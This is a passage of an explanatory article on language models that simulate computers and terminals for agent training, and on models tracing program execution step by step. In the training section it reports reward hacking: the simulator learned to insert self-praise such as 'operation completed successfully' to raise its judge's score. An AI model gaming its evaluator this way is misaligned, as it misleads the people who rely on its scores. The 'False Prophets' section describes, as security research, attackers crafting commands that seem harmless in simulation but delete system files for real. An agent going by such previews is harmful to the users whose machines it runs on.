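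Many agents learn by practice. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This takes a large supply of computers to practise on. A language world model can stand in for them. Given a system prompt c that describes the computer, the actions a so far and the observations o that came back, it predicts the next observation:

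o_{t+1} = f(c, o_1 … o_t, a_1 … a_t)

In a terminal, the action is a command and the observation is what appears on the screen. ChatGPT also predicted the output of commands in Degrave's experiment, although it had not been trained for that task.

### Why not use a real terminal?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives reasons other than saving money for simulating computer systems. The first is variety, since a model can simulate a system from just a written description, even if the system is a company's private software that outside researchers cannot install.

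A simulator also lets researchers trigger rare failures on request. For example, an agent might install software thousands of times before a disk fills up halfway through. Engineers can fill a real disk too, so simulation helps most with failures that are tedious to arrange, such as a remote service that returns half its results and then stops.

Finally, a simulator lets an agent that is still learning practise actions that would be unsafe on a real system, such as deleting a hospital's records or sending payments.

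### Training on ten million recordings

The Qwen team published Qwen-AgentWorld in June 2026 in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It simulates seven kinds of environment: Linux terminals, software engineering tools, web search, servers that offer tools to AI models, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. For the last three, the model predicts a text description of the screen, including its windows and buttons, rather than a picture.

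The training data contains more than 10 million trajectories, which are recordings of actions and the responses to them. To collect them, the team ran agents on real machines, gathered public recordings of terminal sessions, and reused logs from its earlier work on other models.

Training had three stages. The first was ordinary next-token prediction on the recordings and on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity. Many replies in the recordings only repeat the request, so a model learns little from predicting them. The team left these replies in the text but counted only 5% to 10% of their tokens in the training objective.

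Next, the model learned from 7,094 examples to write out its reasoning before each prediction. A general-purpose model made three attempts at each example, and the team kept the best one if it was good enough.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on 92,308 recordings, more than a third of them from terminals. A language model judged each prediction and supplied 90% of the reward, and programs that checked specific facts supplied the rest. The model being trained learned to raise its score from the judge by inserting self-praise into the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The programs helped counter this because self-praise didn't affect their checks. The team also instructed the judge to require exact matches wherever the right output was certain.

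### A computer described in a prompt

The system prompt for Qwen-AgentWorld has up to five parts. Zuo and colleagues give an example for a terminal:

| Part of the prompt | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Task description | Predict exactly what a Linux terminal would show |
| Action space | Keystrokes, including control keys, and how long to wait after them |
| Initial state | Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, 16 GB of memory, a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free |
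| Demonstrations | Sample commands with their output, starting with the download of a code repository |
| Simulation instruction | Act as a machine with 2 GB of free disk space on which an installation fails |

The simulation instruction specifies that when the agent installs PyTorch, the download should reach 100%, and unpacking should then fail with the error "No space left on device". If the agent lists the installer's stored downloads, the downloaded file should still be there. If it runs `df -h`, which reports disk space, the output should show the temporary directory as 100% full.

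On a real computer, these results would all follow from the full disk. Here the prompt specifies each one, so the model has much less to infer. The prompt also contradicts itself, giving 41 GB of free space in the initial state and 2 GB in the instruction. The model has to treat the second figure as a correction of the first, whereas a real disk has only one amount of free space.

Models often fail to follow such instructions. The team wrote programs to check whether simulated terminal output followed them. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed 59.0% of these tests, up from 47.0% for the same model before its special training. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 68.7%. A prompt can clearly change what the simulated machine does, but it is much less reliable than a configuration file needs to be.

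### What a score of 58 means

To compare simulators, the team built a test called AgentWorldBench. They recorded five models working through tasks from nine existing benchmarks on real systems, then cut the recordings off at chosen points. The simulator receives everything up to the cut, including the latest action, and predicts the output that followed. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real output and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities: format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and completeness without padding.

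The judge requires an exact match only where the session determines the answer. If an agent writes 391 to a file and reads the file back, the simulated output must be exactly 391. But if the agent starts a program in the background and the real process number was 18204, a simulated 42731 is just as good. Timestamps and the versions of software installed before the session also need only be plausible. This avoids the problem that ReconPotBench, the honeypot test, had with details the models could only guess.

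The standard makes sense for training agents, which should learn to work on many machines, but it is too lenient for finding out what a command will do on a particular machine.

The table shows the results for terminals and the share of fixed, programmed checks that each model passed. These checks test whether a model's output follows the simulation instructions, gives correct error messages, and reflects earlier changes.

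| Model | Judge's score, out of 100 | Fixed checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | not tested |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.73 | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, before the special training | 55.30 | 51.8% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 53.96 | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, before the special training | 46.13 | 36.8% |

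The judge's score is an average of marks, so 57.73 does not mean that 58% of the outputs were right. If a mark of 1 becomes 0 and a mark of 5 becomes 100, a score of 57.73 corresponds to an average mark of about 3.3 out of 5. A simulator could get that mark for correctly formatted output that contains a wrong number. Across the benchmark, format and consistency got the highest marks and factual accuracy got the lowest.

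The special training raised the small model's judge score a lot and the large model's only a little. Both gained more than ten points on the fixed checks. GPT-5.4 is four points behind the larger Qwen-AgentWorld on the judge's score but more than five points ahead on the checks. One possible reason is that Qwen-AgentWorld's training rewarded it under the same five headings that the judge uses, so it may have learned to produce what judges score highly. The team found that three different judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but all three used the same headings, so their agreement does not rule out this explanation.

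General-purpose models have since caught up. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, ran the terminal test on newer models in October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65 using only the benchmark's standard prompt. The test has only 354 predictions from 76 sessions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Counting bytes and guessing random numbers

Qwen-AgentWorld writes its reasoning before it answers, which gives some evidence of how it reaches its predictions. In one session, the agent displayed a file and several turns later asked for its length with `wc -c`. The model listed the file's characters one at a time, including the invisible ones that end each line, and reached the correct total of 53 bytes. It executed the count step by step rather than just producing a plausible number. ChatGPT had miscounted a much shorter file in December 2022.

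Another prediction took six steps. The agent tried to fetch data from a local web server and pass the reply to a formatting program. The model reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening at that address. The request would therefore fail silently, and the formatting program would receive no input and stop with a particular error.

The model also has limits, which are sometimes noted in its reasoning. In one case, it was asked for the output of a random number generator with a known starting value, which a real computer would reproduce exactly. It wrote in its reasoning that it could not do the calculation, then generated numbers in the right format. The agent using the simulated computer cannot tell that the numbers were not calculated.

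Zuo and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate what the model can do, so the fixed checks are a better guide to how often it succeeds. In terminal tests that depended on an earlier change, such as a file written many turns before, Qwen-AgentWorld was right 51.2% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 56.1%.

### Does simulated practice help on real tasks?

A simulator that makes mistakes may still be useful for training agents. To find out, the team trained agents in simulation and tested them on tasks that didn't involve the simulator.

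The main experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that manage files, email, calendars and web browsing. Qwen-AgentWorld had not been trained on OpenClaw. The team produced 4,000 simulated environments from a small number of real sessions, with different files, accounts and goals. A 35-billion-parameter agent trained in these environments for up to 50 turns per task. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on the Claw-Eval benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench.

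The quality of the simulator made a difference. When the team used Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without the special training, as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, hardly better than with no practice. The experiment shows that good simulated practice is better than none, but not whether it is as good as practice on real OpenClaw systems, because it did not include an agent that practised on them.

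For web search, the team compared an agent trained on a simulated search engine with a copy trained on a live one. They created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 facts, such as the smartphone market in 2029 with real brands and nonexistent phones. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated the search engine. The team instructed it to hint at answers in the search results without giving them in full, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

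Both agents then took WideSearch, a test of filling in tables with facts from the real web. The score combines the share of an agent's entries that were correct with the share of the required entries it found. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached 50.3%, and the agent trained on live search reached 45.6%.

The agent trained in simulation opened more pages as training went on, from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained with real search opened fewer, from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information already. The result is therefore good evidence for making practice harder in a targeted way, but weaker evidence for simulation itself, because ordinary software could also shorten a real search engine's results before the agent reads them.

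Search was also the environment that Qwen-AgentWorld imitated worst, with a score of 37.82. This weakness did not matter in the fictional worlds, because they had no real facts to get wrong.

### Missing information about the starting state

The team also trained agents in simulation to use tools across several services, such as databases and file systems. This practice helped more when the simulator was given detailed instructions. On Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 applications, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after practice without the instructions, but rose to 36.1 after practice with them. On MCPMark, a similar test, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them.

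Zuo and colleagues conclude that the initial state is the bottleneck. If the prompt does not specify what is in a database, the simulator has to invent the contents, and the agent learns from replies that may be wrong or inconsistent. This is plausible, and it fits the honeypot results, where a record of the machine's state made later replies more accurate. But the added instructions specified the state the system should end up in and also made the tasks harder by introducing errors and withholding results, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of better information from the benefit of harder practice.

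### Agents that learn to predict the terminal

An agent can also learn to predict a terminal while it uses a real one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent reads the terminal's output but only its own commands count towards training. If it fails a task, it learns very little, although the error messages on the screen contain plenty of information. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, a paper from Microsoft Research, add a second objective:

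total loss = loss on the agent's commands + 0.05 × loss on predicting the terminal's output

Training reduces the sum of two terms. The first depends on whether the agent completed the task, and the second on how much probability the model gave to the text that the terminal returned. The method needs no extra sessions because the recording already contains that text.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 2.70% with ordinary training to 5.17%. A 14-billion-parameter model went from 5.17% to 10.79%. A third model, first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, barely improved, from 7.64% to 7.87%. When the weight was 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents collapsed into useless behaviour with output that was easy to predict.

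The Qwen team found a similar effect. After training only to predict what computers would return, their 35-billion-parameter agent improved from 33.25% to 39.55% on the same benchmark. When the agent wrote down what it expected to happen before acting, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, the improved agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up where to send the message, and it changed the right setting. The earlier version predicted the opposite order and ran out of time.

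### Simulated screens

Some researchers have tried to simulate the image on the screen, not just the text. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on recordings of a small Ubuntu desktop with four applications. One part of the network keeps a running record of what has happened, and another uses it to draw the next image, about 18 times a second. No operating system runs underneath. The team also edited the game Doom into some of the recordings, and NeuralOS learned to open, play and close it, although Doom had never been on the machine.

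People shown short clips were only slightly better than chance at telling NeuralOS from a real desktop. NeuralOS usually drew the mouse pointer within two pixels of the right place. But when the screen was about to change substantially, as when a window opens, it produced the right kind of change only 37.7% of the time. Some of the misses may have been the right change shown too early or too late, since the delay before a program opens varies. NeuralOS also handled typing poorly.

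In one test of NeuralOS's memory, a user created a folder, closed the window and reopened it about 17 seconds later. The folder was there in 62% of trials. When the user had not created a folder, NeuralOS wrongly showed one in only 2%. These results are better than one might expect from a model trained with gaps of about half a second, but a desktop would be unusable if it lost 38% of new folders.

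In Anthropic's Imagine with Claude (2025), a language model turns the user's requests into structured changes to an interface, according to *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The model specifies what should appear but does not have to draw each letter.

*Neural Computers*, from Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST, describes a more ambitious project than NeuralOS. The long-term goal is a neural network that replaces the whole computer, with no separate processor, memory or operating system. The first versions are video models. For terminals, the team trained one model on about 1,100 hours of public recordings and another on about 128,000 short scripted sessions, about 50,000 of them Python calculations. Each model receives a description of a session and its first image, then generates a video of what follows. The user cannot type anything once the video has started.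 In a test, the model trained on scripted sessions got about 54% of characters and 31% of whole lines right.

The team also gave this second model 100 arithmetic problems, typed into a simulated Python session. It got 4% right. Google's Veo 3.1 got 2%, and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%, possibly because a language model rewrites the prompt and works out the answer before the video model starts. When Zhuge and colleagues changed only the prompts for their own model, its score rose from 4% to 83%.

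The calculation probably took place outside the video model, although the result looks like a prompt acting as a program. In about half of the arithmetic training examples, the description of the video included the correct answer, so the model had learned to copy an answer from the description to the screen. The team acknowledges that the new prompts could provide similar hints, or even shift the calculation to a separate text system. If a prompt describes a session in which someone types `print(17*23)` and 391 appears, the video model only has to draw 391. The team therefore treats the 83% as evidence that the model follows its prompt and draws numbers faithfully, not that it can multiply.

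A simple check would be to put a wrong answer, such as 401, in the prompt. The model would draw 401 if it were copying the answer and 391 if it were calculating it.

### When an agent trusts the prediction

An agent could also use a simulator to preview a command before running it, but mistakes are then much more serious than in training. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that cleans up a project's files. The script finds the project's directory through a variable that is normally set on the servers where such scripts run. The simulator predicts a harmless cleanup, as if the variable were set. But the variable is empty on the agent's real machine, so the script deletes part of the operating system.

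This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can influence the agent's commands could look for actions that seem harmless in simulation and do damage in reality. The researchers tested Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model, an earlier model trained on records of running programs, and caused wrong predictions in up to 95% of attempts for some kinds of script.

Better training would fix only some of these errors. A simulator cannot know every setting on a machine it has never seen. It gives one outcome for a program whose result depends on chance or timing, and no method can predict how long every possible program will run. The simulator's context window also poses a risk because it can still contain a password that the agent has deleted from the real machine. A preview may help an agent notice a bad command, but it should not be used to authorize commands.

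One precaution is to run the program for real when the prediction is doubtful. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that train machine-learning models, which can take hours to run. Its 4-billion-parameter simulator reads a program and predicts its output, starting with the type of error, if any. The system uses the probability the simulator gives to that first prediction as a measure of confidence, and runs the program if confidence is low or if the predicted result would be the best so far.

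The simulator matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that were given only a prompt. All the programs came from the same 17 tasks as its training data, so it may do worse on other tasks. Its more confident predictions were more often right, but confidence would be a less useful guide against an attacker, who would look for programs that the simulator gets wrong with high confidence.

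### Giving the simulator a memory and real tools

AgentWorldBench gives the simulator a correct history before each prediction. In use, the history is the simulator's own earlier replies, so a mistake can carry forward. Long and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An agent played the game in a simulation run by a prompted language model, and the team then repeated the agent's moves in the real game.

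The agent completed 97% of the tasks in simulation, but the same moves completed only 3% of them in the real game. In one case, the agent used the command `put`, which the game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and its later output stayed consistent with that mistake until the agent appeared to have won.

The team's alternative, Trace2Env, builds a reference file from recordings of the real system. The file contains the available commands, examples of their results and general rules. Trace2Env also stores the current state of the simulated world outside the model. For each action, the model looks up what it needs and proposes a reply and a list of changes. Ordinary software checks the changes before saving them. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88% of the tasks in simulation, and its moves worked in 85% of them in the real game. On the terminal test,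 Trace2Env raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 55.76 to 65.42.

A model can update a simulated world incorrectly even when a separate program stores the world's state. *World Agent*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested how well eight models kept such a world up to date as a story unfolded. All eight were worst at cause and effect. For example, a gate might end up open, as the story required, even though nobody had handed over the card that opens it. Scores also fell as the researchers removed ready-made objects and rules and left the models to create their own.

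The most direct way to give a simulator information it lacks is to let it read the real system. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that needs to compare several plans for working on a company's live records. It cannot run them all, because a deletion in one plan would affect the others. Their simulator can read the live system but not change it, and it can run restricted Python. To predict the result of replacing a word throughout a document, it reads the real document and uses Python to make the replacement in a copy, so the model does not have to rewrite the text from memory.

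A simulator can need far fewer lookups if it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. For example, it may have to read a customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find the exception that decides the outcome. If there are K possibilities at each of D steps, a simulator that chooses as it goes needs at most D + 1 lookups, while one that must choose them all in advance needs a number that grows in proportion to K^D. With ten possibilities at each of three steps, the first needs at most four lookups and the second needs hundreds.

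Across three benchmarks, agents that used this simulator to choose between plans had success rates averaging 40 percentage points higher than agents that used a prompted simulator. They also beat agents that used a specially trained simulator by 12 points where the team could compare them. But the live system only shows the state before any plan begins. If a plan starts by deleting a file, the real file is still there when the simulator checks, so the model has to use the text in its context window to keep track of the deletion.

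## Tracing code line by line, and how errors build up

A simulated terminal can go wrong because the model has too little information about the machine it imitates. A short program and its input contain all the information needed, because the code and the rules of the programming language determine what the program prints. Researchers can therefore turn off a model's tools, ask it what a given program prints, and compare the answer with a real run.

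### From *Learning to Execute* to CRUXEval

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever tried to get neural networks to execute synthetic programs. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had a language model write out the values of a program's variables after every line before giving the answer. They called this written work a scratchpad. It contains an execution trace, which is a record of the program's state after each step.

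Models predict a program's output much more accurately when they write a trace first. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Python programs. The version that gave the output directly got 49.3% of short test functions right, and the version that wrote a trace first got 78.7%. The whole trace was correct for only 75.5% of the functions, so the model sometimes reached the right output after a wrong line.

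Chain of Code, a method from 2023, splits the work of running a program between a language model and an interpreter. Suppose a program counts the angry reviews in a list. The interpreter can run the loop and keep the count, but it cannot run a line such as `is_angry(review)` if nobody has written that function. The model supplies the result of that line, and the interpreter continues.

The standard test of tracing is CRUXEval (2024), which contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Its makers chose functions that an undergraduate programmer could work out in their head, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also left out arithmetic, a known weakness of language models. By October 2024, GPT-4 was getting 82% of the outputs right. A related test, REval, tests whether a model can predict the middle of a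 run, such as which line comes next or what value a variable has. A model loses marks if it gets a later answer correct after getting an earlier one wrong.

### A loop written out by hand

This Python program is about as long as the ones in CRUXEval:

```
x = 7
total = 0
while x > 1:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
    else:
        x = x + 1
    total = total + x
print(total)
```

If x is even, the loop halves it. If x is odd, the loop adds 1. Either way, it then adds the new x to the total. A model could write the trace like this:

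| Pass | Is x above 1? | New x | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, yes | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8, yes | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 4, yes | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 2, yes | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 1, no | | |

The program prints 15, but a model can go wrong in several places. By the second pass, the text contains two values of x, 7 and 8, and the model has to use the later one. A computer can't confuse them because it has overwritten the 7. If the model adds x to the total before updating it, the answer becomes 7 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 21. If it stops when x reaches 2, it prints 14. It can also make a mistake in the addition, or do every step correctly and then copy the wrong number at the end.

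The layout of the trace affects how easily these mistakes happen. A full scratchpad repeats every variable after each line, which makes it long. A compact one records only what changed, so the model may have to look further back for a value. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tried a dynamic scratchpad, in which the model sees only the latest state and replaces it at each step, much as a computer overwrites its memory.

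The compact version did best on short functions and the dynamic version on long runs. On a program that simulates a binary counter, the dynamic version got eight of nine inputs right, compared with four for the full scratchpad. Its longest run took 14,055 correct predictions in a row, but it failed on one smaller input.

### What models score now

The most recent scores come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026). They made 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, one inside a loop and one just after the loop ends.

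In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters for each character. The short input has 5 characters and the long one has 1,002. The models had no tools.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
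| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning makes the largest difference, which is consistent with the models needing to write out intermediate steps. The best model now traces most short runs correctly, even though these programs are much harder than CRUXEval's. The newest models may already do better than these scores suggest.

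Models predict the final output correctly more often than the intermediate state, partly because the state questions require more information. In the counter example, the state after the loop includes the number the program is about to print and two other variables. A model can also find an output without tracing the run. The long input in that example is "01" repeated 501 times, so a model could work out a formula for the answer. Chen and colleagues note that their scores cannot distinguish this from step-by-step simulation.

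Models did far worse on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other models got none right. Results on one routine don't show how models do on library code in general.

Some models can also reason backwards from a trace. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of which lines a program had run and asked for an input that would make the program take the same path. The paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches. The best models found a correct input for more than 65% of the paths. An interpreter cannot find such an input simply by running the program, although it can check one.

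### The mistakes models make

To find where traces go wrong, which a score does not show, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning behind wrong answers in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They tested four reasoning models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model traced 427 programs, each with 12 inputs. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the programs and the type of input. They failed about twice as often on extreme inputs, such as empty lists and very large numbers, as on ordinary ones.

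The table gives approximate totals for the four models on valid inputs:

| Kind of mistake | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Counting up from −11 in a loop that should never start |
| Misreported output | 116 | Building "aaayyyaba" correctly, then answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Unchecked logic | 99 | Treating 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
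| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging an `if` condition true when it is false |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving the wrong MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Calculating a list correctly up to a point, then inventing large numbers |

The remaining category is skipped statements, such as an update that the model leaves out of a loop. Computation errors account for nearly half of all failures and include miscounting, such as finding 96 items in a list of 100. When Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models a tool to help with these errors, it corrected 58% of them.

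When the model misreported an output, it had executed the program correctly but gave the wrong answer. A test that checks only the output counts these cases as failures to execute.

### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then:

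n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The chance of a run with no errors falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model run ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Proofs that a prompted language model is a universal computer require exactly 100% accuracy per step.

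This formula sometimes fits closely. The line-by-line model with a dynamic scratchpad got 96.3% of single steps right and needed an average of 8.3 steps per function. The formula predicts an accuracy of 73% on whole functions, and the model got 73.3%.

In another version, the model traced bytecode, the smaller instructions into which Python breaks each line. It got 98.8% of steps right and needed an average of 38.8 steps per function. If errors were independent, it would get about 63% of functions right, but it got 73.5%. Errors clustering in a few difficult functions would explain the difference, because more of the other functions would be free of errors. Many of the mistakes did have a common cause, since the model often failed to pick out the right character in a string.

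In the October 2026 test, length also mattered less than the formula implies. After adjusting for the kind of question, the model and the amount of state, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the length of a run raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, and the true effect could be zero. This may be because models often find a shortcut through a long run. But adjusting for the kind of question also removes some of the effect of length, because the long runs were a separate kind.

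### When the model already has the plan

A model may fail at a long task because it does not know what to do next, or because it makes a mistake in a step it knows how to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

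All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, was less than 50% likely to still be right. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

The models got less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong totals, then tested the model on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

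Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Their accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues added more mistakes to the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so errors are not independent, and each wrong sum makes the next one more likely to be wrong.

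Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards them for being right rather than for continuing the text. They also worked on each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

The team then gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six words. With reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding up a list is easier than running most programs, because the numbers can be added in any order, while each step in most programs needs the result of the one before.

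### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

These results bear on an argument that began a few months earlier with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

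Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and beyond some size they failed every time. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit.

The team then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were poor at following logical steps.

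*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, makes several objections. It is plainly right that the larger versions of another puzzle, in which people cross a river in a boat that holds three, have no solution, and that the models scored zero for not solving them.

Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens or had chosen to stop. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for about 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they misjudged how much room they had. At least one model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

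Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. This is good evidence that the models had learned the algorithm, but the test didn't measure whether they could work through the 32,767 moves themselves, because an interpreter would do that.

Sinha and colleagues' explanation, that the models knew the plan but made mistakes carrying it out, fits most of these results. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete 255 moves only 8% of the time, and having the algorithm in the prompt would not help much. But a constant error rate cannot explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks yet went wrong before move 50 with 12.

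### One move at a time

If occasional slips make long runs fail, a system can check for them at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, asks a model for a single move and the resulting position. Each request contains only what the model needs for that move, so the model has no long history of mistakes to imitate.

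MAKER asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws out replies in the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have made other mistakes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in 970,000 steps, so the whole task would succeed only about a third of the time. With a lead of four, the wrong move wins once in 96 million steps, and the task succeeds 99% of the time. MAKER completed all the moves without an error, using fairly small models that did not reason first.

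However, ordinary software counts the votes and passes the position from one request to the next, so the model carries out each step without having to keep the state or track its place in the program.

Voting also fails if the model usually gets a particular step wrong, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but with 12 pieces on each side, o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 on each side. Different models often got different moves wrong, so a mixture of models might do better.

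When the votes disagree, their remedy, also called LEAD, has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and counts votes for the next move across these plans. A bad move can cause an obvious problem a little later, which gives the model a chance to notice the mistake. With 12 pieces a side, the task takes 168 moves, and o4-mini succeeded in 16% of runs with voting alone and 56% with LEAD.

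### Carrying a hash through 196 steps

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) tested whether a model could itself keep track of the state. The test used MD5, the hash function that ChatGPT failed to compute in December 2022. For a short text, MD5 updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model, gpt-oss-120b, had to call them in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. This takes 196 calls, and one wrong digit makes the hash wrong.

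With one provider, the model finished 34 runs and got 21 right, which by the formula corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 sessions with that provider never produced a hash, because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. The success rate was therefore somewhere between 20% and 62%.

The model's most common error was putting the four numbers back in the wrong order after a round. In seven long runs, it also skipped the same eight rounds, going straight from round 39 to round 48, so these skips were not random, independent errors.

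The model also rarely succeeded when the software removed its earlier reasoning from the context after each turn. In the running-sum task, however, models did well without their earlier reasoning, perhaps because each answer already contained the only number they needed.

Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with more copies of the model, which voted on each result. The models then computed correct hashes without an exact calculator, although software still passed the requests between them.

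### Training on execution traces

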